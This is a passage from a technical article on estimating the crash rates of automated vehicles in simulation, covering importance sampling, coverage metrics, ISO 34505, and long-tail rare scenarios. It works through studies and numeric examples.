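All the cars in these experiments were computer models, and the speed-ups do not count the work of recording traffic to find the exposures. The speed-ups also depend heavily on the stand-in. The cut-in library held 184 of the 3,420 scenarios, and 5% of tests came from outside it, so on average only two or three of the 51 tests would have come from the other 3,236. The result agreed with the ordinary runs, but a developer cannot normally make that check, because it requires the runs the method is supposed to avoid.

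O'Kelly and colleagues used no stand-in and achieved a much smaller speed-up, of 2 to 20 times. Their program ran the car in simulated traffic, picked the most dangerous runs, made similar traffic more likely and repeated the process. One of their two driving systems steered from simulated camera images, so the test included perception as well as driving decisions. They measured how often the time to collision fell below a threshold, which was more common than the crashes in the 2021 study and left less room for improvement. For the rarest event they measured with the other system, 100,000 weighted runs gave a standard error about a third smaller than 100,000 ordinary runs did.

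The best-known result comes from a 2023 *Nature* paper on dense reinforcement learning by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, but crashes are so rare in traffic that a program learning to cause them gets almost no feedback. The dense version keeps only the dangerous moments in the training data. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), this reduced the test miles required by 99.99%. The team tested real cars among virtual traffic on an urban and a motorway test track.

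### A full driving system in simulated traffic

Liu, Wang and colleagues in the Michigan group tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with junctions and roundabouts (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published October 2026). After correction, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

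The result shows that the method can be applied to complete trips, but it is a weak test of the speed-up. At such a high crash rate, about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have been enough to measure the rate to within 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 33 million miles, so a developer would need importance sampling.

The group also tested Autoware separately on 14 driving skills, of which it passed six. It passed all 36 cut-in cases but collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing. Liu and colleagues chose cases to cover the range of possible situations, with more in the riskier parts, and left out those that were trivial or impossible to survive. The percentages are therefore not crash rates, and the group deliberately did not estimate a crash rate from this test.

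### Estimating exposure from recorded driving

The simplest way to estimate a scenario's exposure is to count how often it occurs. For their cut-in test, Feng and colleagues extracted 414,770 cut-ins from recordings made around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They grouped these by gap, in steps of 2 metres, and by speed difference, in steps of 0.4 metres per second. Each scenario's exposure is its share of the total.

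The data set averages 121 cut-ins per scenario, but most recorded cut-ins are mild. A cut-in with an exposure of one in a million would appear 0.4 times on average in a data set of that size. If it does not appear at all, its estimated exposure and test weight are both zero. Even if the tester runs it and the car crashes, the correction multiplies that crash by zero. Analysts can fill such gaps by smoothing the data or fitting a curve, but the estimated crash rate then depends on the curve they choose.

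The severe cut-in calculation also treated the exposure of one in 1,000 as known. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 100 recorded severe cut-ins, and so about 100,000 cut-ins in total. De Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings contain 4.7 cut-ins an hour, and at that rate, collecting 100,000 takes about 21,000 hours of driving. If the test result and the exposure each have an error of 10%, the combined error is about 14%, and running more tests cannot bring it below the 10% due to exposure.

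Treating parameters as independent can cause much larger errors. In the earlier example, it made cut-ins with both a very short gap and a very large speed difference seem 20 times rarer than they were, which would make their contribution to the crash rate 20 times too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this error by counting combinations of gap and speed difference.

The assumption of independence over time is harder to avoid. In the car-following test, the lead car's braking in each second depended only on its current speed, not on whether it was already braking. Suppose a driver brakes hard in one second out of 100, and each second of hard braking has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A three-second stretch of hard braking then begins in 0.64% of seconds. A model that treats the seconds as independent gives one in a million, which is 6,400 times too low. The 2021 study also assumed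 that vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently of one another in each second, but two real drivers may swerve at the same moment to avoid the same obstacle.

The recordings also limit where the rate applies. Feng and colleagues' 2021 study used only recordings of motorway driving in daylight on dry roads. Exposure measured from human drivers may also be wrong for an automated car, since other drivers respond to how it drives.

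### A poor stand-in

In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated overtaking and chose the tests with a stand-in that was more cautious than the car. The estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one. The stand-in avoided some situations in which the car crashed, so the program rarely tested them.

A tester may not notice this, because the margin of error is calculated only from the tests that were run. In the severe cut-in example, the tester reports a 10% margin of error while missing half of the crashes.

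Yang and colleagues addressed this by combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious stand-in. With equal shares of each, the estimates matched those from ordinary driving for all three cars they tested and needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs. Adjusting the shares to suit each car increased this to 43 to 46 times fewer. These speed-ups are far smaller than those in the 2019 and 2021 studies, though the scenarios differ. The method still works only if at least one stand-in has trouble wherever the car does.

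A manufacturer can use its own software as the stand-in, as Feng and colleagues suggest. This should work well for measuring a system the manufacturer already understands. But if an update introduces a new fault, the old version is a poor guide to it, so the manufacturer needs enough tests outside the library to have a real chance of finding the fault.

### Why searching for crashes gives no rate

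Adversarial search is a different method that can look very similar. A program varies the traffic, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash, and repeats until the car crashes. If the program produces 500 crashes in 2,000 runs, the 25% crash rate doesn't measure the car's safety, because a better search program would produce more crashes with the same car.

The tester usually cannot correct the result afterwards. Importance sampling requires the probability of selecting each scenario, which is often unknown for a search program because it picks each scenario in response to the previous ones. The program may also never try a large part of the range. According to *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022), searches based on reinforcement learning tend to return to failures they have already found and cover other possible failures poorly. The 500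 crashes may therefore all come from one fault. A search that finds no crash does not give a rate either, because the program may have searched badly.

However, a crash is useful for finding faults to repair whatever its probability. In the Autoware test, the car sometimes got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in, but only at particular relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. A developer can estimate exposure to such a situation separately to decide how urgent the repair is. O'Kelly and colleagues' method both finds dangerous scenarios and ranks them by how likely they are in normal traffic.

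### When the simulator is wrong

More runs reduce random error but not errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulated brakes are slightly better than the real ones, so that the car crashes in 1% of severe cut-ins in simulation and 2% on the road. After 9,900 runs, the tester reports 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. After a million runs, the standard error is 0.01 points, but the estimate is still half the true rate.

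Simulated drivers also have to make mistakes about as often as real ones. Liu and colleagues made vehicles in their simulator occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle. They then adjusted how often different human errors occurred until the mix of crash types resembled local statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

This is a close match, but Liu and colleagues had tuned the simulator to crash statistics, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They had no real data to check the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times at lights. A simulator can also match the overall human crash rate and still be wrong about how people behave around a driverless car.

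Another approach is to make the simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should reduce the number of crashes that no human driver would cause. To estimate a crash rate, a tester would still need to know how often each kind of situation occurs.

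Liu and colleagues also simplified the Autoware test by bypassing the perception software and giving the system the exact positions of other road users. Their estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles therefore leaves out crashes caused by perception errors, such as failing to detect a pedestrian or misjudging a distance. They name sensor simulation and human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

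Developers can check a simulator by repeating a sample of its scenarios on a test track. Comparing braking distances and reaction times is more practical than comparing crash counts, because every run provides them, while crash counts would take hundreds of runs to compare at a failure rate of 1%. The sample should include scenarios that the car only just survived in simulation, where a small error would turn a pass into a crash.

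### Including severity

Feng and colleagues' test weight counts every crash equally. To estimate harm instead, the tester multiplies each corrected crash by its severity:

harm per cut-in ≈ (1/n) × Σ (exposure / share of tests) × result × severity

Liu and colleagues sorted Autoware's crashes by the speed difference at impact into four levels: up to 5 mph, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and above 15. Speed difference is easy to measure in a simulator but is only a rough guide to injury, since a 12 mph impact may dent a car but kill an elderly pedestrian.

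Severity weights also make the estimate less certain. Suppose a tester sees 100 crashes that all have the same correction. Ninety-nine are minor, with a harm of 1 each, and one is serious, with a harm of 100. The error in the crash rate is about 10%, but the serious crash accounts for about half of the total harm, so the error in the harm estimate is about 50%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 25 times as many runs. The tester can avoid some of these extra runs by including severity in the test weight, so that scenarios likely to end in serious crashes get more tests.

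A tester can report a separate rate for each level of severity, to match Myers and Saigol's separate limits, and so avoid choosing a ratio such as 100 to 1. But each rate then needs enough runs of its own, and the rate of fatal crashes, which matters most, will usually be the least certain.

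## Measuring coverage and choosing a stopping point

A developer also has to decide when the tests have covered enough of the operational design domain (ODD) to stop. The usual evidence is a coverage percentage, calculated against a list of scenarios or conditions that someone has to write. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), for example, calls for tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design, so 95% coverage would mean that the tests covered 95% of the scenarios the designers thought of and chose to count.

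A test adds to coverage even if the car crashes in it, so coverage is different from a pass rate. According to Weissensteiner and Stettinger, most definitions of coverage used for automated driving are inadequate because they rely on simple ratios of passes to failures.

### What the percentage can be a percentage of

**Tags.** De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, check whether a database contains enough examples of each tag in each category of scenario, such as cut-ins with a lorry nearby:

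coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here *N* is the number of recorded scenarios in a category with a given tag, and *n* is the number the developer wants. Capping each count at *n* prevents thousands of ordinary cases from making up for a missing rare one.

They applied this to the drone recordings of German motorways that contained the 2,992 cut-ins mentioned earlier. The 18 tags and 10 categories made 180 pairs. The rarest pair occurred 12 times among more than 200,000 scenarios, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, it was 96.6%, based on the published counts. None of the tags concerned weather, light or road layout, so 100% coverage does not show that the database contains any driving in rain.

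De Gelder and colleagues also measured how much of the recorded driving their ten scenario categories cover. At least one scenario was under way for about 75% of the recorded time, and adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%. Coverage of road users was complete only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead. It fell when the measure included neighbouring lanes, partly because a vehicle two lanes away has no main role in any of the categories.

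These measures help find missing categories, but vague categories can inflate them. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would together cover 100% of the time. Software that detects scenarios where there are none also raises the figure. All these percentages describe the database, so a developer who runs only a sample of its scenarios has to calculate that sample's coverage separately.

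To measure coverage of a parameter space, a tester can divide each parameter's range into steps, which splits a logical scenario into cells, and count the cells that contain a test. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* describes a method by Glasmacher and colleagues that measures volume instead. It draws an ellipsoid around each scenario in parameter space and divides the volume the ellipsoids fill by an estimate of the volume they could eventually fill. The estimate comes from an assumed growth curve that reaches 100% only with infinite data.

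*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) gives an example with 15 junction shapes and four types of road user. If the car must meet each shape and each type at least once, there are 19 cases to cover, but if it must meet every type at every shape, there are 60. Fifteen well-chosen tests would cover all 19 cases but only 15 of the 60 combinations, so the same tests give 100% coverage by the first measure and 25% by the second.

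The gap widens with more attributes. The table shows 40 well-chosen tests of the earlier domain, which had ten attributes with five values each.

| What counts as one item | Items | Coverage from 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| A single value | 50 | 100% |
| A pair of values | 1,125 | 100% |
| A set of three values | 15,000 | at most 32% |
| All ten values together | 9,765,625 | 0.0004% |

*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging simulated tests, averages single-value and pair coverage using a chosen weight. It includes pairs because failures often arise from interactions. The 15 junction tests would score 62.5% with equal weights and 92.5% with a weight of 0.9 on single values. A developer should report both coverage figures, since a reader cannot work them out from the average.

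Saturation measures track how much variety new data still adds. An analyst might count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in the recordings and plot the count against hours driven. Suppose there are 400 after 1,000 hours, 480 after 2,000 and 540 after 4,000. If each further doubling of hours adds three quarters as many new sequences as the one before, the count will approach 720, and the recordings already contain 75% of them. If each doubling keeps adding 60, the count will grow without limit. Three points cannot settle which is right, and without an estimate of how many sequences remain unseen, the analyst cannot turn the count into a percentage of coverage. The curve can also flatten just because the fleet keeps driving the same route.

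### Two requirements, and what they cost

Alexander and colleagues set two requirements for a usable metric. A tester must be able to calculate it as a percentage, and 100% must be attainable in practice. Kilometres driven fail the first requirement because they have no upper limit. The share of faults found also fails it because nobody knows the total number of faults.

| Metric | A percentage? | Is 100% attainable? |
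|---|---|---|
| Tags in each category | Yes | Yes, after removing impossible pairs, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road |
| Recorded time or road users | Yes | Yes, but vague categories make it easy |
| Predefined cells | Yes | Yes, if there are few enough |
| Volume, by Glasmacher and colleagues' method | Yes | No |
| Pairs of values | Yes | Usually |
| All combinations of values | Yes | Not for a realistic ODD |
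| Saturation | No | No |

Testers can reach 100% coverage only by simplifying the world until the list is short. Alexander and colleagues reduced every possible road network to 15 junction shapes by allowing roads to meet only at right angles. This relies on a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that the system behaves, or at least fails, in the same way throughout a box. They give the example of a car that misjudges how long a lorry takes to turn. The fault might appear only if both vehicles arrive from particular directions at the right moment, so a tester could cover all 60 boxes and miss it. Li and colleagues tested autopilots that behaved inconsistently, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

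A tester also has to decide when a combination of elements counts as covered. For a lorry and a particular kind of junction, the looser rule requires only that both appear somewhere on the simulated map. The stricter rule, which Alexander and colleagues consider more powerful, requires the car to meet the lorry at such a junction during the run.

Even a strict tick is weak evidence about the failure rate, because after one successful run the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability in that box is still 95%.

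### An acceptance criterion based on coverage

Weissensteiner and Stettinger tried to turn coverage into a criterion for release. They start from the probability distribution of each parameter, such as the speed of an approaching car. A clustering program divides each parameter's range into slices and picks one test value to represent each slice. A slice's contribution to coverage is the probability that a real case falls inside it. If 12% of cars approach at 40 to 45 km/h, a test at 43 km/h could add 12 percentage points to coverage.

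A developer could reach 100% this way with a few very wide slices. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore add a second measure, the variance within slices, which shows how far real cases lie from the values that represent them. They express it by comparison with a range cut into *j* equal slices, and call *r* = 1/*j* the residual risk. As an example of an acceptance limit, they propose

required coverage = 1 − 1 / (250*r* + 10)

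Testing with 50 equal slices gives an *r* of 0.02 and requires 93.3% coverage. With ten slices, *r* is 0.1 and the required coverage rises to 97.1%. Finer slices lower the requirement, but never below 90%.

In two scenarios at a real junction, sampling with distributions for speed, heading, sideways position and timing reached the same variance with 83% and 76% fewer tests than treating all values as equally likely.

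The criterion makes it harder to pass off coarse testing as thorough. But its "residual risk" measures how coarse the tests are, and Weissensteiner and Stettinger say that the criterion does not represent an accident probability. They chose the values 250 and 10 to illustrate the idea, not from accident data. Because coverage weights slices by their probability, a developer loses the least coverage by leaving out the rare ones, where the car may be most likely to fail.

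### One test suite, three percentages

Suppose a developer divides an ODD into 100 cells and groups them as common, less common or rare, with every cell in a group equally common. The developer then scores each cell's difficulty relative to the common cells. A reference driver fails three times as often in the less common cells and ten times as often in the rare ones. All figures are invented.

| Cells | Number | Share of encounters | Difficulty of each | Number tested |
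|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 95% | 1 | 20 |
| Less common | 50 | 4.9% | 3 | 40 |
| Rare | 30 | 0.1% | 10 | 6 |

The developer can calculate coverage in three ways:

- By count: (20 + 40 + 6) / 100 = 66%
- By exposure: 95% + 4.9% × 40/50 + 0.1% × 6/30 = 98.9%
- By difficulty: (20 × 1 + 40 × 3 + 6 × 10) / (20 × 1 + 50 × 3 + 30 × 10) = 200/470 = 42.6%

The 66% supports a claim about breadth, namely that the testers tried two thirds of the listed kinds of condition. It counts a cell that the car meets every minute the same as one it meets once a year, but it doesn't depend on any estimate of exposure or difficulty. Alexander and colleagues defend this kind of breadth because testers don't always know what is difficult. If they did, they would already know roughly where the faults were.

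The 98.9% supports the claim that, in ordinary service, about 99 encounters in 100 will fall in a cell with at least one test. With the remaining 1.06% untested, a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would still have about 1,060 of them in untested cells. Coverage also depends very little on the rare cells, since testing none of them would lower it by only 0.02 percentage points. Testing just the 20 common cells would give 95%, above the 93.3% in Weissensteiner and Stettinger's example.

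The 42.6% is a useful warning that the testers have mostly avoided the hard cells. It doesn't mean that 57% of the risk is untested, because the rare cells make up 64% of the total difficulty but only 0.1% of encounters.

Multiplying each cell's exposure by its difficulty gives a figure closer to the risk sum. By that measure, the tested cells account for 96.6% of the reference driver's expected failures. If a failure in a rare cell did 50 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the tested cells would account for only 73% of the expected harm. Both figures apply to the new system only if the same cells are hard for it as for the reference driver.

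The choice of percentage also affects what the developer tests next, because a developer with a target for one percentage will tend to run the tests that raise it fastest. Testing the ten remaining less common cells would raise exposure coverage to 99.9% and difficulty coverage to 48.9%. Testing another ten rare cells instead would leave exposure coverage at about 99.0% but raise difficulty coverage to 63.8%.

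### Choosing the weights after seeing the results

The same weights can be used to calculate a pass score. Suppose one car fails only in three of the six rare cells tested, and another fails only in three common cells.

| Pass score over the 66 tested cells | Fails in three rare cells | Fails in three common cells |
|---|---|---|
| By count | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| By exposure | 99.99% | 85.6% |
| By difficulty | 85.0% | 98.5% |

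If the manufacturers choose their weights after the tests, the first can report 99.99% weighted by exposure and the second 98.5% weighted by difficulty. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one learns little about either car. The second car fails in cells that make up 14% of all encounters, yet it meets the 98% threshold the manufacturer claimed at the start.

Changing the cells has a similar effect. Suppose the developer merges the 30 rare cells into three broad ones, each still with a difficulty of 10 and each containing at least one of the six tests. Difficulty coverage then rises from 42.6% to 85% with no new tests. Alternatively, the developer could declare the 24 untested rare cells to be outside the ODD, which would raise coverage to 87%. This exclusion is legitimate only if the car can detect those conditions and stay out of them.

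Giving every part of a coverage score equal weight is also a choice. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) gives each scenario generation method an "ODD Coverage Score", the plain average of six marks from 0.10 to 1 for aspects such as road types, traffic rules and the presence of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. A method with the lowest mark for vulnerable road users and full marks for everything else would score 85%.

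Fixing the weights in advance guards against this only if the developer also fixes the cells, records the date and explains any later change. The developer may have a good reason for a change, such as new exposure data, but the report should then give the result under both the old and the new weights.

### What ISO 34505 asks for

The international standard on this subject is ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), published in June 2025. It covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases by adding steps, a test platform and expected results. According to the scope statement from BSI, the British standards body, it applies to systems at Level 3 and above, which need no constant human supervision. Its criteria include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. It also describes how to evaluate coverage of the system's requirements, its operational domain and the test criteria.

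The standard sets requirements for what the tester does before and after a test run. Before the run, the tester relates scenarios to the ODD and the test objectives, selects them and prioritizes them. Afterwards, the tester compares the test that ran with the one specified, checks the validity of any simulation and evaluates how often the case occurs in reality. The standard gives only recommendations for coverage. An informative, non-binding annex describes a way to rank tests by several criteria at once.

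A manufacturer that follows ISO 34505 can therefore show an orderly process, but an assessor still has to ask why the coverage achieved is high enough. Research offers little help in setting a coverage threshold. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable values to future work, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier complaint that common ways of choosing parameters lack a systematic method for determining meaningful coverage.

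### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Developers would have more reason to trust coverage if tests chosen to increase it found more faults than tests chosen at random. Researchers at the University of York, where Alexander and colleagues proposed the idea, have compared the two kinds of test by deliberately adding faults to simulated cars.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, noted that earlier work had hardly evaluated how well situation coverage testing finds faults. In their own experiments, coverage-based and random testing performed similarly, with a very slight advantage for coverage. Tahir and Alexander later built a generator that favours the conditions it has used least. When the car had faults, random tests produced more failures than this generator. When it had none, both produced the same number.

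Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that Tahir's faults had been too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment at a simulated T-junction with subtler ones. One fault raised the confidence the car needed before it treated an object as a vehicle from the normal 70% to 80%, whereas Tahir's version had raised it to 95%. They expected coverage-guided tests to do better with the subtler faults, but random tests again revealed more failures.

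These results are evidence against a large advantage for coverage, and they are more credible because they come from the group that proposed the idea. But the experiments were small, using a car with one camera at a single type of junction. With one of Proma and Alexander's faults, the coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures than with no fault, which suggests that chance or the car's simple design had a large effect. The comparison counted failures, so it does not show which method would be better at finding a fault that appears only under one rare combination of conditions.

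Proma and Alexander report that in the two earlier studies, the guided method covered more of the possible situations in the same computing time. The higher coverage did not clearly improve fault-finding. None of the three studies compared coverage with road accidents, so they don't show that a car tested to 90% coverage will be safer in service than one tested to 70%.

Coverage is still useful for checking tests designed for other reasons. A cell with no tests is a visible gap, whatever the total. Alexander and colleagues expect this to be its most valuable role. They warn against generating tests automatically just to satisfy a coverage measure, because a program can achieve full coverage with tests that hardly challenge the car.

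### When to stop, and what to report

Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, worked through a narrow case, a lorry reversing its trailer into a loading bay. Their process requires coverage targets and stopping criteria before testing begins. They ran 200 simulated scenarios with different starting positions and angles. They also ran 17 with a one-fourteenth-scale model lorry, one from a central starting position and 16 from extreme ones.

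Even in this confined setting, the lorry sometimes left its safety zone, and Skoglund and colleagues did not set an exact limit on the zone's size. If all 200 simulated runs had been random and successful, the 3/n rule would have supported only a failure rate below 1.5%. Skoglund and colleagues also report sufficient coverage for validating object detection, but they ran no object-detection tests and assessed only whether the test environments could represent the necessary conditions. They acknowledge that judging whether test coverage is sufficient is still difficult.

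A developer can set a stopping point by working back from the tolerable risk. Suppose the 100-cell car may fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. The untested cells hold 1.06% of encounters, so a failure rate of about one in 1,000 there would reach that limit on its own. To stop now, the developer needs evidence from another source that the car fails less often than that in the untested cells. The developer cannot meet the limit by assuming the car always fails there, because each rare cell holds about 0.0033% of encounters, and certain failure in just one of them would exceed the limit more than threefold.

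By this reasoning, testing should continue until the tested cells have enough runs to support their failure rates and the developer can justify an upper limit on the risk in the rest. The two together must stay within the allowance. A coverage percentage does not show whether they do, so a developer who reports one should also state:

1. **The denominator.** Who defined the 100 cells, when and from what sources, and what earns a cell its tick. The developer should also give the number of runs in each cell.
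2. **The weights.** Where the exposure and difficulty figures come from, and whether the developer fixed them before seeing the results. The unweighted 66% belongs beside any weighted figure.
3. **The sensitivity.** How far the result moves under other plausible weights. If the rare cells had a difficulty of 5 instead of 10, difficulty coverage would be 53%. If they had a difficulty of 30, it would be 30%.
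4. **What was left out.** A list of the ten less common and 24 rare cells without a test, with their share of encounters, the worst harm that could happen in each, and the reason for leaving it untested.

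## Allowing for rare and unforeseen scenarios

In that example, the developer can name the 34 untested cells and estimate the risk in each, but nobody can do this for a situation missing from the list. Each missing situation may be too rare to matter alone, but there may be enough of them to matter together. Engineers call such a collection of rare situations a "long tail". If the tail is long enough, a developer could repair every fault that testing reveals and still have a car that is barely safer than before.

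### A billion test miles with two outcomes

Philip Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the clearest version of this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. He imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Each car drives a billion test miles, and the developer fixes every kind of surprise that turns up. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

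| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | all 100 | about 1,000, or 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the repairs | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If a kind of surprise occurs once in *m* miles on average, the chance that *T* miles of testing miss it is e^(−T/m). With 100 kinds of surprise, T/m is 10 and the chance of missing any one kind is about 0.005%. With 100,000 kinds, T/m is 0.01 and the chance is 99%, so the developer makes about 1,000 successful repairs but the car is only 1% safer. Making that car ten times safer would take 230 billion miles of testing, compared with 230 million for the car with 100 kinds.

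*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post from the same year, concludes that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

The two cars are hard to tell apart early on, so nobody knows in advance which case holds. After 10 million miles, each has had about ten surprises. All ten will be different about 63% of the time for the first car, which has 100 kinds of surprise, and almost always for the second, which has 100,000. The difference is clear by 100 million miles, when about 37 of the first car's 100 surprises are repeats and the second car has probably had no repeats. Real traffic is unlikely to match either case. Some surprises will be thousands of times more common than others, so developers will see the common ones repeat and fix them, while the number of rare ones stays unknown. Koopman put a question mark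 after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world.

### Ordinary things in new combinations

A scenario can be surprising without containing anything strange. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person standing at a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both situations for the system to learn the difference.

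A modest number of ordinary elements can combine to produce a long tail of rare scenarios. Suppose a driving system can detect 200 kinds of object, signal and road feature. These form about 1.3 million combinations of three. If only one combination in 100 changes what the car should do, the system still has about 13,000 exceptions to learn.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that harmful events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Each additional variable makes this worse by spreading the same data more thinly.

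The effect of rarity is easiest to see in training, where a neural network improves through many small corrections, each averaged over a batch of examples. If one example in a million is informative, the rest mostly add noise to the average. Liu and Feng prove that a developer can ignore the uninformative examples without biasing the correction, provided that those examples' contributions average zero. If the size of an example's contribution also doesn't depend on whether it is informative, the variance falls to a millionth of its original value or less. The developer still has to recognise the informative examples. These include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn from successful escapes.

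The curse of rarity is partly a statistical problem that better sampling can ease. A tester who knows about a cut-in that occurs once in 100 billion miles can simulate it a thousand times in an afternoon. Sampling has limits even for known events, because the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Koopman's problem is harder because it concerns kinds of event that nobody has put in the simulator. Reweighting the tests cannot account for hand-held stop signs if the simulator contains none, because their probability in every test is zero.

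Liu and Feng also suggest two remedies that don't depend on collecting rare events. One is to develop software that reasons from ordinary driving, as people do after less than 100 hours of lessons, although Liu and Feng consider this an open problem for safety-critical systems. The other is to make dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that detect a pedestrian hidden from the car.

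### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Recordings contain a clue to what is missing from them, namely the kinds of event that appear only once. Alan Turing used this clue in wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

share of future events of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events recorded

If a developer records 10,000 cut-ins and 40 kinds appear exactly once, about 0.4% of future cut-ins will be of a kind not yet seen. This is because 40 of the 10,000 recorded cut-ins have no other of their kind among the remaining 9,999. If the order of the recordings is random, the last cut-in has a 0.4% chance of being one of those 40, in which case its kind was new when it was recorded. The next cut-in should be new about as often.

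The estimate would also distinguish Koopman's two cars. After a billion miles, the car with 100 kinds of surprise has encountered practically all of them several times, so the estimate is close to zero. The car with 100,000 kinds has encountered about 990 kinds exactly once among its 1,000 surprises, so the estimate is 99%. But the developer learns this only after the surprises have happened.

The standard error is roughly the square root of (kinds seen once + 2 × kinds seen twice), divided by the number of events. If 40 kinds of cut-in appear exactly once and 15 appear exactly twice in 10,000 events, the standard error is √70 / 10,000, or about 0.08 percentage points, and the 95% range is about 0.24% to 0.56%.

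Errors in the assumptions can be much larger. The method treats the recorded cut-ins as independent draws from the traffic the car will meet in service. Recordings from sunny motorways can't be used to estimate the unseen share in snow. Events also cluster. If one badly signposted lane closure causes three odd cut-ins in ten minutes, that kind appears three times instead of once, and the estimate of the unseen share is too low.

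The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If the developer sorts cut-ins only by whether a car or a lorry made them, both kinds appear thousands of times and the estimate is zero. If the developer treats every exact combination of speed, gap and angle as a separate kind, nearly all of the 10,000 are unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The 0.4% can therefore be interpreted only alongside the definition of kinds used to calculate it. As with the cells in a coverage score, the developer should fix the kinds in advance and make them fine enough that the car under test can be expected to behave alike within each one.

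With those limits, the estimate can be used to calculate risk. Suppose the car is allowed to fail in at most one cut-in in 100,000, and an estimated 0.004 of cut-ins are of unseen kinds. Even if the car never fails in the kinds already seen, the limit allows it to fail in at most one in 400 cut-ins of unseen kinds (0.00001 / 0.004). The developer cannot test unseen kinds, but can imitate them by withholding some known kinds from development and testing the car on them afterwards. By the 3/n rule, supporting a failure rate of at most one in 400 would take 1,200 independent runs without failure, spread over many withheld kinds. This evidence is still indirect, because a kind that someone has recognised and withheld may be easier than one that nobody has thought of.

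### Generalising from known cases

As developers point out, a car doesn't need to have seen every object that might fall off a van. If it brakes for anything solid in its lane, it can handle most of them. Koopman's figures already allow for this, because they include only the surprises that the car handles unsafely.

The reply is stronger against Koopman's assumption that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each of the 1,000 repairs also fixed 49 related kinds, with no overlap, they would remove half of the 100,000 kinds and halve the rate. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many related kinds each repair fixes. Koopman doubts that a repair always fixes even the fault it targets. He speculates that training a system as a single network from camera to steering makes unwanted behavior hard to remove.

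### Searching for failures automatically

Mobileye, which makes automated driving systems, proposes to find the rare failures deliberately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, published by the company in May, accept much of the long-tail argument. If error falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, cutting it from one in 100 to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. They derive that exponent from a model in which the *i*-th most common kind of event has a probability proportional to 1/i^β:

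exponent = (β − 1) / 2β

If β is 1.25, the exponent is 0.1. With a lighter tail, such as β = 2, the exponent is 0.25 and the same improvement takes 10¹⁶ times as much data, which is still out of reach.

The proposed alternative is an AI agent called Meteor, which examines a failure of the driving software and proposes a cause, for example that the software overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, using descriptions such as "torso visible, no legs", and generates artificial ones if it finds too few. If the software does significantly worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the scenes to the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which a scene as rare as a motorcyclist lying in the road hardly affects. Meteor instead looks for the named scenario with the worst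 error and concentrates on it.

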